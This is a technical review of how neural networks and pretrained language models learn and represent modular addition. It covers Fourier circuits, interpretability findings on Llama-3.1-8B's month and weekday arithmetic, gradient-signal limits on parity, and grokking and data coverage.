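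About two ReLU neurons for each possible wrap are also sufficient. For a whole number t,

t mod p = t − p × [ReLU(t − p + 1) − ReLU(t − p)] − p × [ReLU(t − 2p + 1) − ReLU(t − 2p)] − …

Each bracket switches from 0 to 1 when the total reaches the next multiple of p, so the network subtracts p once per wrap. If r is the result, the network can give answer c the score 2cr − c², which is highest when c equals r. Sixteen operands wrap at most fifteen times, so this takes 30 neurons, two per wrap, plus two more that pass on the total and a constant. An attention layer that weights all positions equally can supply the total, up to a constant factor.

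A one-layer transformer can therefore represent the sum of sixteen residues modulo 257 with 32 neurons. The exponential figures apply only to networks that multiply sines and cosines in a single layer, not to transformers in general. But training may never find the 32-neuron solution, because it needs very precise weights. Its scores can reach 65,536, while the right answer scores only 1 point more than its neighbours.

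### What this means when a model fails

A general solution for adding two residues under a fixed modulus needs few weights. Nanda and colleagues' network had fewer than 250,000, and Llama-3.1-8B has more than 30,000 times as many. If a transformer at least as large as Nanda and colleagues' network fails at this task, its failure is not evidence that the architecture can't represent the function.

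The same network also grokked after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Only its weights changed in that time, so an architecture that fails at the task can still be capable of it.

Some failures come from the architecture, however. Huang and Li studied ReLU networks that have no biases (constants added to each neuron's input) and receive only a count of how often each residue occurs. For 1 + 1 that count is two ones, and for 1 + 1 + 1 it is three ones. Without biases, multiplying the input by 1.5 multiplies every output score by 1.5, so the same answer still scores highest. The network must therefore give 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 the same answer, regardless of its width or how long it trains.

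The solutions above also assume one fixed modulus, for which the network can store the circles in its embedding. If the modulus changes with every question, as it did in the tests of Llama-3.1-8B, the angle of each residue changes too. The number 45 is almost half a turn modulo 97 but only two fifths of a turn modulo 113. The model would have to work out the angles from the modulus in the question. A small circuit for addition modulo 113 doesn't show that an equally small one can do this.

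## What do pretrained language models do instead?

A pretrained language model already has ways of handling numbers before it is fine-tuned on modular addition. Llama-3.1-8B is the best-studied case. When asked for the month six months after August, it uses ordinary addition to get 14 from 6 and 8, then converts 14 into February, rather than moving round a circle of twelve months. Many of its wrong answers come from converting a correct sum into the wrong month.

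The internal features behind these sums fit the decimal system. If fine-tuning builds on them, moduli such as 10 and 100 should be easier to learn than 7, 23 or 113. The evidence on this prediction is indirect, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### Questions about months, weekdays and hours

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 1,538 questions that require modular addition without mentioning it. The questions asked which month (modulo 12), weekday (modulo 7) or time on a 24-hour clock comes a given number of months, days or hours after another. That number ran up to two full cycles.

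For offsets within one cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of month questions, 92% of weekday questions and 97% of hour questions. For longer offsets, accuracy fell to about half on all three. Accuracy depended most on whether the answer wrapped past the start of the cycle. The table sorts the questions by their ordinary total, counting January and Monday as 1.

| Questions | Total within one cycle | Between one and two cycles | Between two and three cycles |
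|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| Hours | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% |

A network that added angles on a circle of twelve months would not show this pattern. Adding four months would be the same rotation from November as from January, and December would be no more of an end point than June.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, accuracy within one cycle dropped to 19%. The model also did badly on questions that named the modulus. It thus has a partly working procedure for months that it doesn't reliably apply to the same sum in mathematical notation.

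### The ordinary sum behind the answer

Feucht and colleagues found the intermediate sum by patching, which means copying part of a model's internal vectors from one run into another and observing how the answer changes. To choose what to copy, they first used an optimization procedure to search each of the model's 32 layers for at most 16 directions, out of 4,096, that carried one piece of the question. For example, if a set of directions carries the starting month, copying it from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer to December, two months after October.

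The model combined the starting month and the offset at layer 18, at the last token before the answer. Just before that layer's feed-forward step, the researchers could swap the starting month and the offset separately. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, but they could now swap the result. Plain sums such as "6+8=" used the same step, even though the researchers had searched separately for each task.

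They then patched between the two kinds of problem:

- **From a sum into a month question.** Vectors from "6+8=" should make the model answer February, whatever the question was. For months, this worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. For all three kinds of question, it worked at least 40% of the time.
- **From a month question into a sum.** Vectors from "six months after August" should make the model answer 14, whatever the two numbers were. This worked in more than 60% of cases, if answers that were too high by exactly 100, such as 114, also count.

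The second experiment is the stronger evidence that the model computes an ordinary sum. Totals of 3 and 15 both mean March, so a model that had already reduced the total modulo 12 would treat them the same. After patching, however, they produced different numbers. The patch also never made the name of a month more likely, so at layer 18 the vectors apparently held a number that the model had not yet converted to a month.

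Patching also showed that the model can compute the correct sum and still answer wrongly. For example, it got "twenty months after October" wrong. October is month 10, so the total is 30 and the answer is June. When the researchers copied the vectors into a plain addition problem, the model answered 30. Across the month questions the model got wrong, the correct total appeared in 63% of interventions. In the other 37%, the sum may have been wrong or the patch may have failed, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

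Feucht and colleagues found, as earlier researchers had, that Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle at the word for the month in the question. At the position where the model produces its answer, however, a circle of months appeared reliably only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the addition. Finding a circle in a model is therefore not enough to show that the model calculates by rotating around it.

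The researchers did not work out how later layers convert 14 into February, the step that modular addition adds to ordinary addition. They also cannot fully explain why the weekday results fit only if the numbering starts from an unusual place, with Monday as 5 in the patching experiments.

### Circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10

Fourier features encode a number by its position on one or more circles, using a sine and a cosine for each circle. A circle's period is the interval at which numbers land on the same point. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a point, so the position gives the last digit. A circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

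Small networks trained only on modular addition also place numbers on circles, but the periods of those circles fit the modulus. Feucht and colleagues looked for the periods in Llama-3.1-8B by training simple linear predictors on plain sums, one pair for each period from 1 to 150. The periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 stood out. The same circles appeared when the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours.

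The predictors could have picked up a pattern that the model doesn't use. To test this, the researchers moved the vectors to the positions for a different total and checked the answer. For example, on "four months after March", changing the total from 7 to 6 should change July to June. Averaged over all questions, the answers shifted as predicted, even though the predictors had not been trained on calendar questions. But the changes had to be ten times as strong as the original signal, and they largely failed on some individual questions, so these features do not fully determine the answer.

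Much of the addition depended on only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward network. Switching them off reduced accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, and on months within one cycle from 81% to 37%. Switching off all the other neurons in that network instead left accuracy at 86% and 78%. Each of the 28 responds at one of the six periods, and neurons with the same period jointly produce the position of the sum on that period's circle. Two of them distinguish odd from even totals, and without these two the model gave more probability to answers that were off by one.

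A circle with period 10 is enough for addition modulo 10, but not modulo 12. Totals of 14, 24 and 34 all end in 4 but stand for February, December and October, so the model needs the whole total to determine the month.

### Why the features fit base 10

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, looked for the source of these periods. They trained a 300-million-weight transformer on ordinary web text and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's residue from its embedding. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, the scores were:

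| Residue modulo | Score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.1 |
| 10 | 85.4 |
| 5 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 34.9 |
| 3, 7 and 9 | near 0 |

Part of the signal comes from the words around numbers. When Fu and colleagues swapped the numbers in one text for those in another, the score for modulo 10 fell from 85.4 to 28.8. Periods were far more common than readable residues. Even a count of how often each number occurs in the training text had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, although no classifier could read residues from it. A peak at period 10 is therefore weak evidence that a model can use the last digit.

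In another experiment, the researchers trained new models from scratch on six-digit addition in different bases. The classifiers read residues perfectly modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. They could not read any residues in base 16, which can't be written as a product of two smaller coprime numbers. The preferred moduli thus came from the notation, not from anything in the transformer that favours 10.

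Long additions also contain modular addition. Llama 3 has a single token for every number from 0 to 999. If a model splits long numbers into such groups and one group requires adding 654 and 789, it gets 1,443, writes 443 and carries 1. Each group of the answer is therefore the sum of two groups and any incoming carry, modulo 1,000. Models that Fu and colleagues trained on sums of up to nine digits consistently learned features with periods 2, 5 and 10, but models trained only on sums below 1,000, which need no carry between groups, did not.

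Other studies found the same preference for base 10 in pretrained models. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained classifiers to reconstruct numbers digit by digit from a model's internal vectors. For Llama 3 8B, they recovered 91% of the numbers in base 10 but usually no more than 20% in other bases. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, trained classifiers on written numbers and then applied them to calendar words. The classifier for residues modulo 10 was correct for ten of the twelve months and the one for modulo 12 for only eight, even though modulo 12 fits months better. The classifier for modulo 7 got every weekday wrong.

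### Digit by digit, or by rules of thumb

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues describe addition in pretrained models as three parallel calculations, for the units, tens and hundreds. They looked for groups of neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one column, then copied one group's activity from one sum into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578, and 261 + 512 is 773. Copying the units group's activity from the second sum into the first should change only the last digit, giving 573.

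In Llama 3 8B, this intervention produced exactly the expected number in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70B version, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The interventions often failed, but when they changed the answer, they mostly changed the intended digit. OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. This pattern is most surprising in the Llama and OLMo models, which encode a number such as 347 as a single token and have to separate the digits internally.

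This account is close to that of Feucht and colleagues, since a circle with period 10 represents the units digit. One difference is that the main experiments on digits used only sums without carries, so no column wrapped around. In a follow-up on Llama 3 8B, Baeumel and colleagues concluded that the model uses the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) also studied Llama 3 8B, but they argue that it solves arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one coherent algorithm. In this account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the operands or the result. The two accounts are partly compatible at the level of individual neurons. For example, a neuron that responds only to even totals follows a simple heuristic and is also a Fourier feature with period 2. The accounts differ on how well the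 neurons work together as a general method.

Other models may depend less on such circles. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) identified the internal directions that control the answers of Gemma4-12B-it. The directions most closely aligned with Fourier features accounted for 23% of the effect of changing all of them, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. The account of months and sums may therefore apply better to Llama than to language models in general.

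### Which moduli should be easier?

If a model already encodes the last digit of a sum, it can learn addition modulo 10 by reading out that digit. The final digit or digits are also enough for any other modulus that divides a power of 10, such as 2, 5, 20, 50 or 100. Every digit can affect the residue modulo 7, 23 or 113, so the model has to compute the residue from the whole sum or learn new features with a suitable period.

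The clearest test of this contrast compares two neighbouring moduli. In *Principled Understanding of Generalization for Generative Transformer Models in Arithmetic Reasoning Tasks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers from scratch on modular addition, with one modulus per model and usually 100,000 examples. They trained on four-digit operands and tested on operands of one to nine digits. The last column gives the accuracy their theory predicts for long inputs.

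| Modulus | 4 digits | 5 digits | 6 digits | 9 digits | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 101 | 100% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 150 | 100% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| 200 | 100% | 99.8% | 98.9% | 93.5% | 100% |
| 201 | 99.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

For modulus 100, only the last two digits of each number matter, because the other digits contribute multiples of 100. For example, 11,234 + 15,678 and 34 + 78 both leave a remainder of 12. A model can therefore ignore the other digits and still answer correctly for numbers of any length.

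According to Xu and colleagues, the models learned to use only the last four digits because they had never seen a fifth. For modulus 101, this turns 11,234 + 15,678 into 1,234 + 5,678 and gives 44 instead of 46. Since 10,000 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101, dropping the fifth digits changes the residue by the sum of those digits. The models score exactly 0% at five digits because that sum is between 1 and 18, so it is never a multiple of 101. With six digits, the dropped parts can add up to 101, so a few answers are correct by chance.

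In general, the predicted accuracy is the greatest common divisor of p and 10,000, divided by p. For 150 this is 50/150, or one third, because 150 shares the prime factors 2 and 5 with 10 but is also divisible by 3. The measured scores are close to the predictions.

On inputs of up to four digits, the models were almost perfect for both 100 and 101. The difference appeared only on longer inputs, so the results do not show that 101 is a hard modulus to learn. In a reasoning test such as iGSM, every operand is a residue from 0 to 22, so the model never has to handle longer numbers than it saw in training. Xu and colleagues' models also had no pretraining and read numbers one digit at a time, so the experiment tests the effect of decimal notation and leaves open whether pretrained features help.

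An earlier result also weakens the prediction. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti tested Llama 2 models, which made most of their errors when reducing modulo 100, even though 100 is a power of 10.

Ordinary addition may help even with an awkward modulus such as 23. Two residues modulo 23 add up to one of only 45 totals, from 0 to 44, so a model that adds correctly could learn the residue for each total instead of learning all 529 pairs separately. A pretrained model could then have an advantage over an untrained one even for modulus 23, although it would still need more training than for modulus 10. This is an inference from the months experiment, and none of these studies tested it.

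### What fine-tuning does to these features

Fine-tuning on arithmetic does not always make the residue of a sum easy to find. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on ordinary addition with operands of up to 15 digits. The fine-tuned model got 94.4% of new sums of those lengths right. They then trained linear classifiers on the model's internal vectors for 9,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 999 and tested them on 3,000 others.

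| What the classifier had to find | Guessing | After ordinary fine-tuning | With extra training on number tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first operand | 10% | 87.0% | 99.6% |
| Last digit of the second operand | 10% | 98.1% | 99.8% |
| Whether the sum is odd or even | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| Sum modulo 5 | 20% | 25.4% | 95.8% |
| Sum modulo 10 | 10% | 12.7% | 84.8% |
| Sum modulo 100 | 1% | 1.4% | 9.6% |

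After ordinary fine-tuning, a linear classifier could barely recover the last digit of the sum from these vectors just before the answer began. The model must still have computed the digit somewhere, since most of its answers were correct. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, linear predictors recovered the sum's position on circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. The two models differ in size and training, so the cause of the contrast is unclear.

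The extra training helped only somewhat with longer numbers. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 26.7% on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training, but was still only 0.1% on numbers three or four digits longer.

Two other studies compared models before and after fine-tuning on mathematical tasks. *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis* (2024) examined a Llama model fine-tuned with LoRA on simple arithmetic. For "3+5=", two neurons that already mattered in the original model became more active in all five fine-tuned versions, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) used tasks that the pretrained models did badly on and found that new circuits formed, mainly through changes in the connections between components. Addition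 under an unfamiliar modulus is closer to the second case, but it includes an ordinary sum that the model can already do.

No published study appears to have tracked the base-10 features through fine-tuning on a new modulus, which could show which of two methods the model learns. If a model fine-tuned on modulus 23 still computes the ordinary sum and then reduces it modulo 23, patching should reveal intermediate totals, such as 30 when the answer is 7, and errors may cluster on sums of 23 or more, as they did in calculations with months. If it learns to add angles instead, features with a period of 23, or a fraction of it such as 23/2, should appear, and sums of 23 or more should be no harder than smaller ones.

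## Why does training give so little signal when sums wrap around?

A network that ignores even one operand in a modular sum does no better than guessing, so training cannot reward partial progress. This helps explain why the training loss often stays flat when a sum has many operands. It does not explain most failures with two operands, where networks usually fit their training examples but get new pairs wrong.

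### A sum with one operand missing

If N operands are independent and each is equally likely to be any residue modulo q, their sum modulo q is independent of any N − 1 of them. When N − 1 operands are fixed and sum to s modulo q, the answer is s + x modulo q, where x is the remaining operand. As x runs through the q residues, s + x modulo q takes each residue exactly once, so every answer has probability 1/q, whatever the fixed values are.

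A model that uses all but one of the operands has an accuracy of 1/q. Its loss cannot fall below ln q, the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

In ordinary addition, a sum can be estimated with one operand missing. If three of four numbers are 5, 17 and 9, and the fourth is from 0 to 22, the total is from 31 to 53. A guess of 42 is wrong by at most 11. Modulo 23, the three known numbers add up to 8, but the answer can still be any of the 23 residues.

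The table shows how much a model gains from using each additional operand when there are four, all drawn uniformly from 0 to 22. For the ordinary sum, it gives the root-mean-square error of the best guess, which replaces each missing operand with the mean, 11.

| Operands used | Typical error, ordinary sum | Correct answers, sum modulo 23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.3 | 4.3% |
| 1 | 11.5 | 4.3% |
| 2 | 9.4 | 4.3% |
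| 3 | 6.6 | 4.3% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% |

Each training step computes the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and then moves the weights a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. A model learning ordinary addition can lower its loss by starting to use one more operand, but in modular addition this doesn't change the loss until the model uses every operand at least a little.

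The proof assumes the missing operand is equally likely to take any value. If that operand is zero half the time, a model that ignores it but adds the others correctly is right half the time. Some training methods exploit this by making more of the operands zero, which also makes the training sums wrap less often.

### Parity and the variance of the gradient

Most of the theory about learning modular sums concerns the parity function, which is the sum of bits modulo 2. Parity is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if the number is odd.

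Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network to find the parity of a hidden subset of d bits. The network had one hidden layer with 10d ReLU neurons, more than enough to represent the parity of any subset. Learning became harder as d grew, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing within a reasonable training time.

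To explain this, they asked how much the gradient reveals about which subset is the right one. Take a network with fixed weights and compute the gradient once for every possible target function. The variance of the gradient is the mean squared distance of these gradients from their average. If it is tiny, training moves the weights in almost the same direction whatever the target is. (This is different from the random noise that comes from training on small batches of examples.)

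Their theorem makes three assumptions:

- The possible targets are uncorrelated with one another, and the mean square of each is at most 1. Parities of different subsets meet this condition if the bits are random and the two outcomes count as +1 and −1.
- The network's output is differentiable with respect to its weights, and the mean squared length of this derivative is at most G².
- The loss is either the squared error or, for targets of ±1, a classification loss whose slope is limited to 1.

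The variance is then at most G² divided by the number of possible targets. There are 2ᵈ subsets of d bits, so with 30 bits the bound is G² divided by about 1.07 billion.

The reason is easiest to see for squared error. If f(x) is the network's output and h(x) the target, the gradient is the average of (f(x) − h(x)) times the derivative of f with respect to the weights. Only the product of h and the derivative depends on the target, so the useful signal is the correlation between the two. The derivative cannot correlate strongly with many uncorrelated targets at once, because its squared correlations with them add up to at most G². With a billion targets, the average squared correlation is at most a billionth of G².

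This bound applies to any architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't avoid it. But it doesn't fully prove that training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The formal impossibility results need further assumptions, such as a small error in every gradient.

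In *Gradient Descent Fails to Learn High-frequency Functions and Modular Arithmetic* (2023), Takhanov, Tezekbayev and colleagues extended the argument to multiplication by a hidden number modulo a prime p. They proved that the variance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√p, apart from logarithmic factors, so a gradient method needs substantially more than about p^(1/6) steps to identify the hidden number. This is a serious obstacle for the huge primes used in cryptography, but for p = 257, p^(1/6) is only between two and three. We can therefore conclude little from this result about the small moduli in reasoning tests.

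### When the target is known in advance

Plain modular addition uses every operand and has no hidden subset or multiplier. There is therefore only one possible target, and the bound of G² divided by 1 is too loose to show that the variance is small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that their problem is hard because the subset is chosen at random, and that a suitable LSTM can learn the parity of all the bits. *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless attributes the flat training loss on long modular sums to this small variance, an explanation that needs an extra step.

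The independence proof partly explains the weak signal. The signal is still the correlation between the target and the network's derivative. Any part of the derivative that ignores even one operand is uncorrelated with the modular sum, so only the part that depends on all the operands jointly can contribute. The rest of the explanation depends on how large that part is in a network with random starting weights.

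*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) explains the weak signal for parity. It proves that, for random weights without a bias, the squared correlation between whether a ReLU neuron is active and the parity of n bits averages less than 6e^(−n/4), which is below one in a million for 64 bits. It also shows that a network with one hidden layer, trained with small random perturbations from ordinary Gaussian starting weights, needs exponentially many steps to learn even a known parity. With typical widths and starting weights, this second bound only becomes meaningful at roughly a thousand bits, so it establishes the trend but gives no useful figure for a sum of 16 operands.

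The starting weights can determine whether a function is easy or practically impossible for a given architecture to learn. In *Learning High-Degree Parities*, Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved that a similar network learns the parity of all the bits perfectly, in a manageable number of steps, if its hidden weights start as random choices of +1 and −1. With Gaussian starting weights, it stays at chance.

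The signal is much stronger if only a few operands matter. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network, including transformers, to compute the parity of two, three or four hidden bits in inputs of up to 30 bits. Given a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the trials. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of the input length, with an exponent proportional to the number of relevant bits. A sum of two operands is therefore a very different learning problem from a sum of 64, even though a model that ignores one operand performs at chance in both.

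### Why the solution is hard to find and easy to lose

The results on fixed parities concern simple networks without attention. Hahn and Rofin (2024) studied transformers in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* and looked at the region of weight space around a solution instead of the gradient at the start of training.

Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes that would flip a function's answer, averaged over all inputs. The parity of n bits has average sensitivity n, because every change flips the answer. The average sensitivity of a majority vote grows only as √n, since most votes are not close, and that of a function that copies the first bit is 1. A modular sum is as sensitive as parity in this sense, because replacing any operand with a different residue always changes the answer.

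Hahn and Rofin proved that a transformer computing a highly sensitive function must sit in a sharp minimum, a narrow pit in the loss. They measured sharpness by shifting all the weights slightly in a random direction and taking the mean squared change in the output. For a function with outputs of ±1 and a transformer much wider than it is deep, this change is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, however small the shift, once the inputs are long enough. For parity, that ratio is 1. A single bit normally has little influence on an attention average over n positions, so the network has to amplify small differences greatly. A slight change in the weights disrupts this amplification.

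A simple circuit for modular addition could compute the ordinary total, then subtract q for each wrap. If a small change in one weight makes the total 0.1% too large, the effect depends on the number of operands. With two operands modulo 257, the average total is 256, so the error is about 0.26 and rounding removes it. With 64 operands, the average total is 8,192, so the error is about 8 and the answer is wrong. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) builds on a similar observation about parity, that a feed-forward layer that has to switch back and forth more often has higher curvature, which should make the minimum sharper.

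Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, using ten random starts per length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority and the other less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In the average over 39 successful runs at 25 bits, the loss dropped to zero at the same moment as sharpness jumped. When the model wrote out the parity of each successive part of the input, sharpness stayed low even at about 300 bits, because each step then depended on only two values.

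The 39 successful runs also show that training can find a sharp minimum at this length. The theorem describes the shape of the loss for very long inputs, not how training moves through it. It covers only inputs made of bits and transformers that can attend to the whole input, whereas language models attend only to earlier positions. It therefore makes the difficulty of long modular sums plausible but doesn't predict how many operands are too many. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) found that sensitivity grows in proportion to input length for multiplication and for finding a median, as it does for parity.

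### Counting the wraps

The number of wraps is a simpler measure of difficulty. The average operand is (q − 1)/2, so the average total of N operands is N(q − 1)/2. Dividing by q gives the estimate that Kikuchi and colleagues use:

expected wraps ≈ N(q − 1)/(2q).

This is close to N/2 for any large modulus, but it is slightly too high because it includes the unfinished last turn of the circle. The independence proof shows that the remainder is equally likely to be any residue, so it averages (q − 1)/2. Subtracting that from the average total and dividing by q gives the exact figure, (N − 1)(q − 1)/(2q).

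| Operands | Modulus | Estimate | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 257 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 23 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| 64 | 257 | 31.9 | 31.4 |

With two operands, just under half of the sums wrap. With 64 operands, a network has to distinguish totals that have wrapped dozens of times, and at each wrap a small error in the total changes the answer completely.

The count captures the effect of more operands but misses much of the effect of a larger modulus. Kikuchi and colleagues tested the training method of Saxena and colleagues, which adds zeros to the training sums, with a million examples and a separate token for each residue. These are the shares of exactly correct answers on ordinary test sums:

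| Operands | Exact average wraps in the test | Modulus 31 | Modulus 97 | Modulus 257 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.4–3.5 | 98.6% | 74.9% | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7.3–7.5 | 80.7% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 15.0–15.4 | 38.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |

Accuracy decreases down each column as the number of wraps increases, but it also decreases across each row, where the number of wraps barely changes. A larger modulus means more tokens to learn, fewer examples of each and more possible answers.

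When the same researchers gave the model each residue as a point on a circle, and accepted answers that were off by up to 5% of the modulus, the size of the modulus mattered far less. With 16 operands, the model scored 92% to 94% for all four moduli from 257 to 974,269. With 64 operands, it scored 36% to 56%. The number of wraps therefore reasonably predicts how hard it is to find the right part of the circle, but not how hard it is to pick the exact residue.

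### Two failures on the loss curves

With many operands, a network may fail to fit even its training data. Kikuchi and colleagues report that the training loss does not fall with a practical amount of compute unless the training data includes some easier problems. If the model chooses among q tokens, the training and held-out losses then both stay near ln q.

The loss can plateau at a different value if the model answers in another form. Saxena and colleagues had their models output a point and measured its squared distance from the correct point on a circle. A model with no information about the answer does best by guessing the centre, which is 1 away from every possible answer, so its loss stays at 1. Their models often got stuck at this loss in harder settings.

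With two operands, the usual failure is different. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained soon got every training example right, while their held-out accuracy stayed low. In *Exploring Grokking* (2024), a transformer trained on only 15% of the pairs had not improved its held-out loss after 25,000 passes through the data, and its held-out accuracy stayed close to zero. The held-out loss can also rise while the training loss falls, as it did from about step 100 to step 100,000 in a modular division experiment in *Grokking* (2022).

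| Failure | Training loss | Held-out loss | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network does not fit | Flat near ln q | Flat near ln q | Chance |
| The network fits but does not generalize | Falls towards 0 | Stays high, often above ln q | At or below chance |

The independence proof applies to all possible inputs taken together, so it doesn't rule out fitting a small training set. In a sample, one operand can carry information about the answer by chance. If 30% of the pairs modulo 113 are in the training set, each first operand appears with about 34 second operands, and so with only about 34 of the 113 possible answers. A network that learned which answers go with each first operand would lower its training loss from 4.73 to about 3.5 without learning to add. Its predictions on held-out pairs would get worse, because the correct answer to each is one of the roughly 79 that never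 appeared with that first operand in training.

Ten million sums of 16 operands modulo 257 contain almost no such accidents. Each value of the first operand appears in about 39,000 examples whose answers are spread nearly evenly, so the network gains little from this shortcut. It also has too many examples to memorize easily.

The shape of the curve therefore depends on more than the number of operands. Barak and colleagues produced both shapes on sparse parity by changing only the supply of data. The loss stayed flat and then dropped suddenly when the network saw new examples at every step. With small fixed samples, the network fitted the training data first and generalized only later.

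The loss can stay flat even with two operands if the network first has to find them. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of 16 numbers to add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. Every training step used new sequences, so the training and held-out losses were practically the same. Both stayed flat for a while and then dropped abruptly. During the plateau, the model copied the first number correctly, as the task required, but mostly repeated the same token in the other positions.

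Attention to the right pairs was improving before the loss fell. When Gopalani and Hu started a new run with the attention weights and embeddings from a finished one, the plateau disappeared. Starting with the finished feed-forward layer did not help. The bottleneck was finding the two operands, not adding them. This fits the independence proof, since attending to only one of the two numbers gives almost no information about their sum.

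The training loss on the answer token can distinguish these cases, while a low test score alone cannot. In tests such as iGSM, where a model writes out each step, a single addition usually has two operands modulo 23 and wraps at most once, so the theory of vanishing gradients gives little reason to expect failure. If the training loss on such a step is close to zero but the model still gets new pairs wrong, the more likely cause is that it has seen too few of the 529 pairs or has not trained for long enough.

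## How much data and training does a general solution need?

Small transformers can learn to add two residues modulo 97 or 113 from a fifth to a third of all possible pairs, but this can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. When trained on more than half of the pairs, they generalize almost as soon as they fit the training examples. Fine-tuning usually lasts only a few passes, so its success depends heavily on coverage, the share of possible inputs that appears in the training data.

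### What 1,000 random examples cover

There are p² ordered pairs of residues modulo p. One random example misses a given pair with probability 1 − 1/p², and N examples all miss it with probability (1 − 1/p²)^N. The expected coverage is therefore

1 − (1 − 1/p²)^N, or about 1 − e^(−N/p²).

For 1,000 examples, this gives:

| Modulus | Possible pairs | Coverage | Coverage if 5 + 3 also counts as 3 + 5 |
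|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 23 | 529 | 85% | 97% |
| 97 | 9,409 | 10% | 19% |
| 113 | 12,769 | 7.5% | 14% |

A model that only stores its training examples would correctly answer every sum modulo 10, about 85% of random sums modulo 23, and about 8% modulo 113.

If the model must answer a longer problem directly, the training examples cover a much smaller share of the possible inputs. For example, the expression (ab + cd) mod 23 has 279,841 possible inputs, so 1,000 examples cover less than 0.4% of them.

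### Generalization long after fitting

Alethea Power and others first described the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing in *Grokking*. They trained a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights on half of all division problems modulo 97. It got almost every training problem right within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. They turned off weight decay for this run to show how late generalization can begin.

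With less data, the delay grows quickly. On another task, combining two reorderings of five items, removing one percentage point of the data at around 25–30% coverage increased the number of steps needed by 40–50%. At that rate, removing five points would make training five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training examples did not grow. Weight decay helped more than any other change to the training method, and with it the network needed less than half as many examples as with most of the others.

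Nanda and colleagues varied the share of pairs for addition modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1:

| Share of pairs in training | Number of pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or 20% | 1,277 or 2,554 | No generalization within 40,000 passes |
| 30% to 50% | 3,831 to 6,385 | Generalization after a delay |
| 60% or more | 7,661 or more | Immediate generalization |

They looked inside the network trained on 30% of the pairs to see what happened during the delay. At regular points in training, they removed the five frequencies of its final angle-adding algorithm from its scores and measured how much worse it did on the training examples. They also tested the network with only those frequencies left. Training went through three phases:

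- **Memorization (up to pass 1,400).** The network fitted the training examples without using the five frequencies.
- **Circuit formation (passes 1,400 to 9,400).** Training and held-out loss stayed flat, but the network relied more and more on the five frequencies, so angle addition was gradually replacing the stored answers.
- **Cleanup (passes 9,400 to 14,000).** Weight decay removed what was left of the stored answers, and the held-out loss suddenly fell.

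In all five runs with different random starting weights, memorization ended at around pass 1,400. The later phases came at different times.

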